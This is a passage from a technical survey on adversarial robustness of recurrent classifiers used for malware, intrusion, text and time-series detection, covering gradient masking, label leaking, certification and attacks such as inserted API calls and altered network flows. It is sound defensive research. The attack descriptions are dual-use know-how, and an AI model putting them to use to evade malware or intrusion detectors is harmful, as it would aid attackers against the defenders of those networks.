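The limits on the attacker may matter even more. Removing packet lengths and delays lowered the flow detector's per-packet accuracy by only 2.4 points, so retraining could make it robust by teaching it to rely less on those two features. The malware detector can't become robust this way, because the inserted calls come from the same vocabulary as the malware's own. To test whether the retrained flow detector still relies on lengths and delays, one could replace them with fixed values and measure how often its output changes.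 It probably still uses them to some extent, since retraining left its accuracy essentially the same, while removing them lowered it.

Discrete inputs are a weaker explanation. They make attacks harder in one respect, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing one call with another is never a small change. *MaskDGA* (2019) also shows that retraining once on discrete inputs can work well against a fixed attack. It tests classifiers that recognise domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. The attack uses gradients from a separate convolutional network to replace half of a name's characters. Adding 2,000 altered names to the training data and training for two more epochs raised an LSTM's F1 score under this attack from 0.53 to 0.91.

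That attacker never looks at the target model, so retraining the model doesn't change the altered names. These names also often contain underscores, which never occurred in the original malicious names and may be easy for the model to learn as a sign of the attack. Against DeepDGA, which generates whole names with a neural network, the same retraining raised the LSTM's F1 score only from 0.74 to 0.77 and lowered a bidirectional LSTM's score from 0.78 to 0.64.

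More recent work on related detectors also reports gains. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, built 32 white-box attacks on domain-name classifiers, 19 of which made unprotected classifiers miss almost every malicious name. They report that adversarial training significantly improved robustness without reducing detection performance. Their method trains on altered internal representations as well as altered names, so discrete input does not rule out robustness to white-box attacks. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) retrained intrusion detectors with a third class for adversarial traffic, and the average success rate of attacks fell from 0.56 to 0.25, though the gain varied between attacks. Neither result is specific to recurrent classifiers, so they can't resolve the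 disagreement between the two LSTM studies.

The two LSTM studies can separate only some of these factors. Rosenberg and colleagues show that adversarial examples add little to an ensemble, and Hartl and colleagues show that flow accuracy depends little on the features the attacker controls. Neither study varies the number of rounds, the type of input or the attacker's limits while holding the rest fixed. Retraining the malware LSTM for several rounds, and the flow LSTM for only one, would test the number of rounds, which is the most practical of these explanations. Both experiments would need to report the share of adversarial examples caught and the size of the changes.

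### What an adaptive test must contain

The attack must use the final retrained weights and every other part of the deployed system that affects the verdict. If the system also filters its input or compares two scores, as sequence squeezing does, the attack has to defeat these checks too. An attacker that is a trained model must be trained again against the retrained classifier. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) makes this point about a non-recurrent malware detector, which it hardens against an attacker trained by trial and error. Held-out examples from the attacker used in retraining come from the same distribution as the retraining examples, so they don't reveal blind spots that a newly trained attacker could find.

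Besides FGSM and an iterative attack at the same budget, the test should include an attack that searches for the smallest change and at least one attack left out of training. Both 2019 studies tested their retrained LSTMs with the kind of attack used in retraining, so neither shows how the LSTM would handle a different adaptive attack. On API calls, the choice of attack can make a large difference. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) chose both which call to insert and where to insert it, and evaded a newer recurrent detector with an average of 27 insertions, compared with 202 for an earlier attack by Rosenberg's group.

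Testers also need to show that the search was long enough. They can keep doubling the iterations and adding starting points until the success rate stops rising. If a much larger budget doesn't help either, as with PGD on the flow detector, they should suspect a flaw in the attack before crediting the defence.

Whether an attack evades a recurrent classifier depends on the alarm rule, so the test must apply the same rule as the deployed system. The malware LSTM flags a program if even one window looks malicious, so an attack has to get every window through. If each of ten windows has an independent 90% chance of passing, the whole program passes only 35% of the time. The flow detector gives a verdict after every packet, so a flow that looks benign at the end may have raised an alarm at the fifth packet. Where the hidden state carries over from one window to the next, the attack must compute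 gradients across the boundary, because a change in one window can affect the verdict on a later one.

The attack should stay within the attacker's limits at every step of the search, as it did in both studies. If the tester lets the attack shorten packets and corrects them only at the end, the corrected flow may no longer fool the classifier, and the tester will then mistake a badly designed attack for a robust classifier.

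Testers should report the share of malicious sequences caught at several budgets, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 93 inserted calls, along with the ARS or the median size of change. They should also report clean accuracy, false alarms and recall for each type of intrusion. They need two controls, the original classifier and one retrained for just as long on clean data alone. Without the second control, they could mistake the effect of new weights for the effect of adversarial examples, as could easily happen with the 48.32% in the malware study. They should average each figure over several retrained networks. Rosenberg and colleagues averaged five runs for random insertions but report no such average for the gradient attacks.

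## When robustness to FGSM and BIM is false

A retrained classifier can score well on fresh FGSM and BIM examples and still be easy to fool. Both attacks rely on the gradient at or near the clean input, so they fail if that gradient vanishes or points the wrong way, even when a perturbation well within the budget would cause a misclassification. Researchers have found that training can cause this problem in image networks through label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting.

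### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that the Inception v3 networks they trained on FGSM images did better on attacked images than on clean ones. They call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can reveal the label. The table compares such a network with one trained and tested on a one-step attack toward the least likely class, which doesn't need the true label.

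| Attack in training and test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

They define a label as leaked if the network classifies an example correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because several steps produce a less predictable pattern. They also trained a network on FGSM examples generated with its own predicted labels instead of the true ones. Its accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16 was only 40.0%, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training.

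The effect can also occur without showing in the overall accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier and found that it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation. It reports the same effect with attacks that never used the true label and treats leaking as a natural result of one-step training. Its evidence is a slightly negative correlation between gradients for some small values of ε. When the correlation is negative, a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss and so help the network.

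Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with the predicted label instead of the true one. This does little for an accurate two-class detector, because the labels differ only on sequences it misclassifies. At 99% clean accuracy, the attack changes on only 1% of sequences. Aiming for the least likely class doesn't help either, because with two classes it is the other class. The perturbation still follows a simple pattern that depends on the class. BIM or a random starting point is a better check.

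### Gradient masking

One-step training can reward gradient masking, which leaves adversarial examples in place but makes the gradient a poor guide to them, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained. The training loss depends only on the example that the one-step attack finds. The network can lower it by becoming robust to every change in the budget, or by bending its loss surface near the clean input so that one gradient step leads somewhere harmless. In the second case

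L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where x_FGSM is the FGSM example. The network has learned to make the attack weak.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images at ε = 16. Both networks have an error rate of 22.0% on clean images.

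| Attack | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The attack with a random step uses half the perturbation budget to move in a random direction and the other half for a gradient step from the new point. It computes only one gradient, like the plain attack, but caused more than twice the error rate on the adversarially trained network. It was also more effective against that network than an attack with two gradient steps, so a first step along the gradient at the clean image was less useful than a random one. Adversarial examples computed on a different network also caused more errors than the plain white-box attack.

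The trained network's average gradient was larger than the standard network's (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss surface was not flat. But a one-step attack achieved 7% of the loss that an iterative attack did, down from 19% on the standard network. The cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

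Kurakin and colleagues had already found that adversarial training on one-step examples did not make a network more robust to BIM. At ε = 16, their adversarially trained network classified 23.2% of BIM images correctly, compared with 25.9% for an ordinary network.

BIM can miss masking too, because it starts from the clean input. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) retested ATDA, a one-step defence for image networks, on handwritten digits. After training with a lower learning rate, the network scored 98.03% under FGSM, 19.91% under BIM and 1.23% under PGD. BIM and PGD differed only in PGD's random start. At the original learning rate, the scores were 96.37%, 73.97% and 54.75%, so a tester who used only FGSM would have chosen the worse network.

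To prevent masking, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training examples on other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained could not weaken those attacks. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. White-box iterative attacks still worked about as well as before.

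Masking is also common in other defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two exceptions, showed no signs of masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The weakness therefore comes from training on a poor attack, and training on a strong one can avoid it.

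### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also collapse partway through. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term catastrophic overfitting for cases where accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training data. It found the collapse more likely when the attack starts at the clean image or takes too large a step, and under some learning-rate schedules and training lengths.

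*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the loss on FGSM and PGD examples while an image network trained on FGSM examples. The two losses were similar at first, but once the network began to mask its gradient, the loss on PGD examples became much larger than the loss on FGSM examples. With PGD training, the difference stayed small throughout.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained on FGSM without early stopping ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs, while networks trained on ten-step PGD kept 50.48%.

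Starting FGSM from a random point delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 on CIFAR-10, according to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). The random start is less effective at larger perturbation budgets. At ε = 16/255, training with it gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* points out that it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate, and notes in support that training collapses again if the step is too large. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the key is the network's ability to recover from collapse. Its experiment left out the random start and trained on PGD examples for a few batches whenever the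 network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust, while training with a random start but no PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

*Fast is better than free* recommends measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training data and stopping when it drops. In the vehicle loop described earlier, a 20-step PGD check on 50 windows would take 1,000 forward-and-backward passes per round. A round of FGSM training takes about 12,200, so the check would add roughly 8%. Dang and colleagues decided when to stop using accuracy under FGSM, which can stay high after accuracy under PGD has collapsed.

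### Traces in recurrent classifiers

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on label leaking, gradient masking during training or catastrophic overfitting with a recurrent classifier, and recent studies of recurrent detectors provide only hints. Dang and colleagues' FGSM-retrained LSTM (2025) was slightly more accurate under FGSM than on clean windows, which is the typical symptom of label leaking. However, the difference was only three windows out of 190, and the version retrained on hard examples did not show this pattern.

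Studies from 2026 found large gaps between FGSM and PGD on recurrent detectors, such as the attention LSTM of Evwiekpaefe and colleagues. These gaps don't establish gradient masking either, because PGD should be a stronger attack than FGSM on any network whose gradient changes sign within the perturbation budget.

The vehicle loop may be less prone to masking than ordinary FGSM training. Most examples in its repository come from earlier versions of the LSTM, so the current LSTM can't lower its loss on them by distorting its own gradient. Examples from the fixed networks of Tramèr and colleagues have the same effect.

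### Saturation and vanishing gradients

Recurrent classifiers can also have poor gradients for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues list numerical instability and long computations in which each output becomes the next input among the causes of unusable gradients. An unfolded recurrent network is such a computation. *MUTEN* (2021) notes that gradient masking can arise naturally when gradients vanish over successive operations.

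Rounding at the output is the simplest case. Suppose we multiply the score of the two-step network from the first worked example by 100. Its sign stays the same for every input, so no decision changes. For the clean input (0.3, 0.2), the score rises from 0.365 to 36.5, and the probability of the correct class is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ below 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, this probability rounds to exactly 1, as it does for any score above about 17.

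When the predicted probability of the true class is computed as exactly 1, common software computes the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score as that probability minus 1, which is 0. By the chain rule, every input gradient is then 0, and so is its sign. FGSM therefore returns the input unchanged at any budget, and so does every step of BIM.

An attack on the raw score avoids the problem. The derivatives of the score are 81.4 for x₁ and 177.9 for x₂. Subtracting 0.2 from each input gives (0.1, 0.0) as before, where the score is −20.0 and the class flips. The network is exactly as vulnerable as it was, but FGSM and BIM would report perfect robustness on this input. (With 64-bit arithmetic the gradient would just survive.)

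A saturated gate causes a similar failure inside the network. For example, suppose a classifier has one input x and the score 2σ(100x) − 1, where σ is the gate function used earlier. At x = 0.3 the gate is σ(30), which rounds to 1, and its computed derivative is 0, so the raw score has no gradient either. Yet a change of 0.4 moves x to −0.1, where the gate is almost closed and the score is about −1.

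If a forget gate closes halfway through a sequence, almost no gradient reaches the earlier inputs via the memory cell. A permitted change at that step might reopen the gate and let those inputs affect the output again, but FGSM computes its gradient only once, while the gate is still closed.

Gradients also shrink as they pass back through the sequence. In the two-step network, each step back multiplies the gradient by at most 0.5, so it falls to about 10⁻³⁰ over 100 steps and rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic after roughly 150. Until then, max-norm FGSM moves even the earliest inputs by the full ε, whereas the L2 version that Dang and colleagues trained on hardly changes them. A tiny gradient is masking if a larger change to the input, still within the budget, would substantially affect the result. Otherwise, an early input may have a tiny gradient because it has almost no influence on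 the result.

### Do gradient attacks fail on recurrent networks?

In *TSFool* (2024), Wang, Du and colleagues made the much stronger claim that gradient attacks can't perform well on recurrent time-series classifiers because the recurrent loop "prevents direct model differentiation". Their attack first approximates the LSTM with a weighted automaton, then looks for sequences that the automaton classifies correctly and the LSTM gets wrong. For each one, it takes the nearest correctly classified sequence of the same true class and moves it toward the misclassified one until the LSTM's prediction changes.

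In the 2022 preprint *TSFool*, Wang and colleagues attacked LSTMs on ten datasets from the UCR Archive. They compared their own attack, also called TSFool, with five others. FGSM, PGD (which they treat as the same method as BIM) and the combined attack Auto-Attack had a perturbation budget of 0.3. The other two were JSMA, a white-box attack that uses the Jacobian, and HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. The main comparison ran these five attacks on all test sequences but TSFool only on the sequences it had selected. The appendix adds results that make the comparison fairer.

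| Attack | Average success, all test sequences | Average success, sequences selected by TSFool |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 83.94% |
| PGD (BIM) | 76.84% | 81.01% |
| Auto-Attack | 80.11% | 84.29% |
| JSMA | 83.53% | 79.43% |
| HopSkipJump | 83.17% | 83.22% |
| TSFool | 83.93% (extended version) | 87.76% |

Wang and colleagues compare TSFool's 87.76% with the other attacks' results in the first column, which gives it an 11-point lead over PGD. On the same selected sequences, its lead is under 7 points over PGD and 3.5 over Auto-Attack. On all test sequences, the extended version is only 0.4 points ahead of JSMA, which also uses derivatives of the LSTM.

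The claim about differentiation is wrong as stated. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that the chain rule applies once the network is unfolded, and Wang and colleagues used such gradients in their own experiments. They cite the computation needed to unfold long sequences as an obstacle, but on these datasets FGSM took 0.002 seconds per sequence and PGD took 0.13 seconds.

The success rates in the first column, which appear to be error rates after the attack, also understate the strength of the gradient attacks. If an attack reverses every prediction of a two-class LSTM, it also corrects the LSTM's original mistakes, so the error rate afterwards equals the original accuracy. On ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, the LSTM's accuracy and Auto-Attack's success rate were both 74.00%. The two figures also match on three of the other five two-class datasets, so Auto-Attack probably reversed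 every prediction on all four. Across the six two-class datasets, PGD reached about 90% of the success rate that reversing every prediction would give, and FGSM reached about 82%.

One dataset does support a weaker version of the claim. On PPOC, a set of bone outlines, the error rates correspond to these accuracies for the same LSTM, which was 78.69% accurate on clean data:

| Attack on PPOC | Accuracy under attack | Average change, share of the data's range |
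|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.73% | 64.13% |
| PGD (BIM) | 39.52% | 32.71% |
| Auto-Attack | 21.31% | 33.26% |
| HopSkipJump | 21.31% | 1.61% |

HopSkipJump, which doesn't use the model's gradients, fooled the LSTM more often than PGD did, with changes about one-twentieth the size. Adversarial examples therefore lay much closer to the original inputs than the points FGSM and PGD reached. The gradient attacks may have overshot, as FGSM did in the earlier gate example. Even though this LSTM had no adversarial training, testing it only with FGSM would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by 36 points.

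TSFool's clearest advantage is its smaller perturbations, which averaged 4.63% of the data's range over the ten datasets, compared with 22.71% for PGD. Wang and colleagues also tried it for adversarial retraining on ECG200. After 100 epochs, the LSTM's errors on clean and attacked test data were about the same as with PGD retraining, although late in training its clean error fell with TSFool and rose with PGD. One dataset is weak evidence that TSFool is better for retraining.

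### Diagnostics for a false result

The checks below can show whether a high score under FGSM or BIM comes from a robust classifier or a failing attack. Most are based on the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Success keeps rising, or FGSM beats BIM at the same budget | The search stopped too early or got stuck |
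| Random restarts | Success rises with each restart | The gradient at the clean input misleads the attack |
| Much larger budgets | Success levels off below 100% | The attack fails even where adversarial examples must exist |
| Attack on the raw score | It beats the same attack on the loss | Rounding at the output removes the gradient |
| Black-box attack | It beats the white-box attack | The gradient hinders the attacker |
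| Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the budget | It finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed | The gradient hinders the attacker |

Different checks catch different faults, so a tester who runs only one could miss a fault. On the two-step network with the enlarged score, more steps don't help because BIM never leaves the clean input, but an attack on the raw score works at once. A random start within a budget of 0.2 has about a 23% chance of landing where the loss gradient is nonzero or the class has already flipped, so ten restarts succeed about 93% of the time. With the saturated gate, attacking the raw score doesn't help, but about one random start in three works.

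Testing with larger budgets reveals both faults immediately, since FGSM's success rate stays at zero however large ε becomes. One retrained vehicle LSTM scored 98.95% under DeepFool, which is a similar warning sign because DeepFool has no budget.

*MUTEN* attacks an ensemble of slightly altered copies of the classifier, made without extra training, whose gradients may be usable even if the original's is masked. A tester could check a retrained LSTM the same way by making copies of it and adding a little noise to their weights. If examples made on the copies fool the original more often than direct attacks do, the original's gradient is probably masked.

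The gradients of Rosenberg and colleagues' retrained malware LSTM were still useful to an attacker, although the black-box check suggests otherwise. The LSTM detected 48.32% of altered malware in the white-box test but only 12.39% in the black-box test. The check is valid only if the white-box attack uses the current model's gradients, and the 48.32% seems to come from stored examples. The adaptive attack did use those gradients, and it lowered detection to 11.16%.

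Masking therefore probably does not explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues' explanation, that examples able to fool two networks differ in kind, remains possible. Testing it would require black-box examples known to predate retraining.

Passing every check does not prove robustness. Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs may not cover all cases of masking. They ran their own attacks for between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as many as each needed to converge, while the vehicle studies used 5 and 20 steps of BIM.

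### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and each new attack can only lower that bound. If a tester attacks 200 windows and fools the classifier on 40, true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 80%. If another attack fools it on 25 of the remaining windows, the bound falls to 67.5%.

A proof, or certificate, shows that no change within the budget can alter the class of a particular sequence. If a method proves this for 90 of the 200 windows, robust accuracy is at least 45%. The other 110 windows are not necessarily vulnerable, because the method may be too coarse to prove that they are robust.

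Interval arithmetic is the simplest such method. It replaces each input with the range of values that the attacker can choose, then computes the range of each hidden state and finally of the score. In the two-step network, both inputs push the score in the same direction everywhere, so the lowest score comes from the lowest inputs:

lowest score = 2 · tanh(0.2 − ε + 0.5 · tanh(0.3 − ε)) − 0.3

This is positive for every ε below about 0.132, which proves that no attack can flip the class within that budget. FGSM succeeds just above it, so the bound is tight. The result does not depend on gradients, and multiplying the score by 100 does not change it.

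Gates make the bounds much looser. In the earlier gate example, the score is 10 · σ(x) · tanh(x) + 2 and the input is x = −0.5. The class first flips at x = −ln 2 ≈ −0.693, a change of 0.193. Interval arithmetic combines the largest gate value in the range with the most negative candidate value, although no single x produces both, so it can prove robustness only up to about 0.062. For budgets between 0.062 and 0.193, the classifier is robust at this input, but interval arithmetic can't prove it.

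Splitting the range into pieces reduces the error. With ten equal pieces, interval arithmetic proves the example robust at ε = 0.15. But a sequence of 10 steps and 40 features has 400 inputs, and splitting each into ten pieces would give 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations. POPQORN, a certification method for recurrent networks including LSTMs and GRUs, encloses the product of gate and candidate between two planes, which accounts for some of the dependence between them. Another approach treats the perturbation at each step as a control signal acting on the hidden state and uses control theory to derive robustness margins.

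Any looseness in these bounds can grow from one hidden state to the next, so long sequences are harder to certify. For an LSTM over hundreds of steps, the largest perturbation proven safe may be far smaller than the smallest one found to fool the classifier, and the true limit could lie anywhere between the two.

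## Sequence changes that FGSM and BIM do not represent

FGSM and BIM add a small number to each value in a table of fixed size. A real attacker may instead swap words, delay an event or send extra messages. For example, attacks on the malware detector of Rosenberg and colleagues inserted system calls, which FGSM and BIM cannot do at any value of ε. A classifier could therefore resist every FGSM and BIM change and still be easy to fool with changes like these.

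### Perturbed word vectors

A recurrent text classifier looks up each word in a table of vectors, called embeddings, and reads the vectors in order. A word has no gradient, but its vector does. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this to train an LSTM of 1,024 units. They joined all the word vectors of a text into one long vector s and changed it by

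r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s, θ)

p is the probability that the LSTM assigns to the correct label y. The formula is the L2 version of FGSM, applied to word vectors. Miyato and colleagues recomputed r at every training step and added the loss on s + r to the ordinary loss. They also rescaled the embeddings to unit variance, because otherwise the LSTM could make the perturbation negligible by learning very large vectors.

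A second version, virtual adversarial training, penalises any difference between the predictions on the original and perturbed text. It needs no labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled IMDB film reviews. The error rates below are for 25,000 unaltered test reviews.

| Training method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.39% |
| Random perturbations, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random perturbations, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
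| Adversarial perturbations | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial perturbations | 5.91% |

Adversarial training led the model to classify about 295 more reviews correctly than ordinary training did, while random noise on the same labelled reviews added only about 48, so the direction of the perturbation matters. However, virtual adversarial training by itself raised the error on a small set of short film reviews from 17.9% to 19.1%.

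These figures show better generalisation, not resistance to an attacker. Miyato and colleagues wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed vector matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They measured the loss on perturbed test embeddings and found that the adversarially trained LSTM eventually overfitted even the task of resisting those perturbations, but they did not attack the words themselves.

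By a rough calculation, the perturbations are much smaller than a change of wording. The IMDB embeddings have 256 dimensions with unit variance, so a typical word vector has a length of about 16. At ε = 5.0, which worked well in training, a perturbation spread evenly over an average review of 239 words moves each vector by only 0.32. In the adversarially trained models, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of at least 0.159, or about 9 units for vectors of typical length, so replacing that one word would exceed the limit for the whole review.

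An attacker also cannot easily turn a successful perturbation back into text. *Using Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing* (Bělohlávek, Plátek and colleagues, 2018) points out that the word nearest to a perturbed vector is normally the original word, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the attack.

The table's results come from a study that trained recurrent networks for question answering and text classification on embeddings perturbed with FGSM. They are test accuracies for bidirectional GRUs on four of the study's eight datasets. The bAbI tasks are questions about short artificial stories.

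| Task | Ordinary training | Dropout | Adversarial examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 1 | 73.8% | 73.8% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| bAbI 2 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 30.8% | 29.9% |
| bAbI 6 | 47.9% | 56.5% | 67.2% | 69.8% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 64.4% | 61.6% | 63.5% | 64.7% |

Bělohlávek and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples act as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. The examples helped only large networks, which overfitted heavily without them. The 19-point gain on bAbI 6, a set of yes-or-no questions, started from a low base, since the ordinary GRU's loss of 0.694 was almost the same as the 0.693 that comes from giving both answers equal probability. Like the IMDB error rates, these results come from unaltered text, so they don't show how either network would handle replaced words.

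### Distance and meaning in time series

Even for numerical sequences, which have no vocabulary, a norm can be a poor measure of how much a sequence has changed. The max norm and the L2 norm compare each time step only with the same step in the other sequence. An example is a sequence with one spike, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and two altered versions of it.

| Altered sequence | Max norm | L2 norm | Distance after alignment |
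|---|---|---|---|
| Spike one step later, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| No spike, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a sequence that is flat except for a one-step spike, removing the spike is a smaller change in the L2 norm than delaying it by one step. If the spike is a heartbeat, delaying it probably preserves the meaning of the sequence, but removing it does not.

A perturbation with a small norm can also change a sequence's true class. Suppose a class is defined by a bump only 0.1 high. A budget of 0.1 is enough to erase the bump, but the retraining loop would still store the flat sequence under its original label. The classifier would then train on a wrong label and learn to ignore the bump that defines the class.

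Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, replace the norm with a distance based on alignment. An alignment π pairs the steps of two sequences in order, from the first pair to the last, and may match one step with several. Its cost d_π is the sum of the differences between paired values. The last column of the table gives the cost of the cheapest alignment, known as the dynamic time warping distance. Belkhouja and colleagues use a smooth version that combines all alignments:

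D(x, x′) = −ν · log Σ_π exp(−d_π(x, x′) / ν)

As ν approaches zero, D approaches the dynamic time warping distance. The gap is at most ν times the logarithm of the number of alignments. Two sequences of six steps have 1,683 alignments, so at ν = 0.01 the gap is at most 0.074. The smooth version has a gradient, which makes it usable in training:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over a of [ L(θ, x + a, y) − λ · D(x, x + a) ]

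The inner search is for a change a that raises the loss L while keeping the aligned distance small, and λ sets the balance between the two. Computing D exactly takes time proportional to the square of the sequence length, so Belkhouja and colleagues sample a fixed number of alignments at each training step and keep a running average. They report that their networks were more robust than networks trained with earlier methods.

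Alignment ignores how long a value lasts. The sequences (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) have a dynamic time warping distance of zero, since the single 1 in the first can match all four 1s in the second. This may suit comparisons of heartbeat shape, but a network detector has to distinguish a brief burst of traffic from a sustained flood. The method also keeps the number of steps fixed, so it does not cover attacks that lengthen the sequence.

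### Inserting and deleting points in handwriting

In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) attacked classifiers that read handwriting as a sequence of pen positions. A CNN scores the importance of each time step. Each edit deletes the most important point and inserts a new one halfway between two neighbours where importance is lowest, which keeps the sequence length constant. The attack repeats this until the CNN's prediction changes or it reaches a limit.

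Inserting and deleting points can change a sequence's coordinates a lot without changing the drawing much. Suppose 50 evenly spaced points form a straight stroke from −1 to 1, with neighbours about 0.041 apart. An insertion near one end and a deletion near the other shift all the points in between by one place. Three such pairs of edits move those points by about 0.122, which exceeds the FGSM budget of 0.1 that Tamura and colleagues used for letters and digits, although the line on the page is the same.

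They computed every attack on the CNN, then submitted the same altered characters once to a two-layer bidirectional LSTM. The table gives accuracy.

| Attack | Lowercase letters, CNN | Lowercase letters, LSTM | Chinese characters, CNN | Chinese characters, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 96.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| FGSM | 64.5% | 90.8% | 65.2% | 90.1% |
| BIM | 20.2% | 89.6% | 53.5% | 89.6% |
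| Inserted and deleted points | 18.4% | 59.7% | 29.2% | 53.6% |

BIM and the edits did similar damage to the CNN on lowercase letters, but only the edits transferred well to the LSTM. The edited letters also had a higher structural similarity to the originals, at 0.809 compared with 0.627 for BIM and 0.551 for FGSM (1 means identical images). Tamura and colleagues used no human judges, so it is less certain that people would find the edited letters natural.

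The researchers showed that edits can defeat an LSTM even when transferred FGSM and BIM examples barely affect it. The LSTM may still be vulnerable to BIM examples computed on its own gradients. The researchers did not test a retrained classifier, so their results do not show whether retraining on FGSM or BIM would help against the edits.

### Altered traffic that affects later traffic

A recurrent detector carries its hidden state from one network flow to the next, so an attacker may be able to change how a flow is classified by altering only earlier flows. In the two-step network from the first worked example, FGSM flips the class by moving each input by 0.2. An attacker who can change only the first input can also flip the class by lowering that input from 0.3 to just below −0.098. This change of about 0.4 is twice as large as the change FGSM makes to each input.

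*TEAM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack on plain RNN, LSTM and GRU detectors that read eight flows at a time. The attacker uses an autoencoder to rewrite the first six flows, leaving the last two unchanged, so that a substitute detector classifies all eight as normal. The attacker trains this substitute on half of the target detector's training data.

Earlier flows may affect the substitute more or less than they affect the target. To reduce this mismatch, Liu and colleagues multiply the substitute's recurrent weights by a constant. On denial-of-service flows in the NSL-KDD dataset, with a GRU as both substitute and target, this raised the share of altered flows that the target classified as normal from 59% to 100%.

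The effect on the unaltered flows was smaller and depended on the substitute. The table shows how often an LSTM detector missed unaltered denial-of-service flows in the same dataset.

| Substitute used to alter the first six flows | Seventh flow missed | Eighth flow missed |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 21.78% | 21.24% |
| Plain RNN | 18.99% | 21.99% |
| LSTM | 49.78% | 33.47% |
| GRU | 30.25% | 28.96% |

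With an LSTM substitute, the detector missed more than twice as many flows in the seventh position, and the effect was weaker one flow later. With a plain RNN there was almost no effect. The attack could also make probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, easier to detect. Flows altered with a GRU substitute reduced the LSTM's miss rate on the next unaltered probe from 25.82% to 4.63%. Liu and colleagues report that the largest increase in missed flows across all their experiments was 95.57%, far more than any in their NSL-KDD results.

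High success rates also mean little for attempts to gain remote or administrator access, because the detectors already missed over 90% of these attempts before any adversarial attack.

Standard FGSM retraining alters every flow in a window, so the detector never trains on an unaltered intrusion that follows altered traffic. Engineers could add this case by perturbing only the earlier flows and training the detector to classify the later ones correctly.

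Some of the altered flows may be impossible in real traffic. Liu and colleagues change only features they consider irrelevant to an attack's function. For port scans in their second dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, these include both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, but nothing in their training loss makes the autoencoder keep the two consistent.

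### Valid packets on an industrial network

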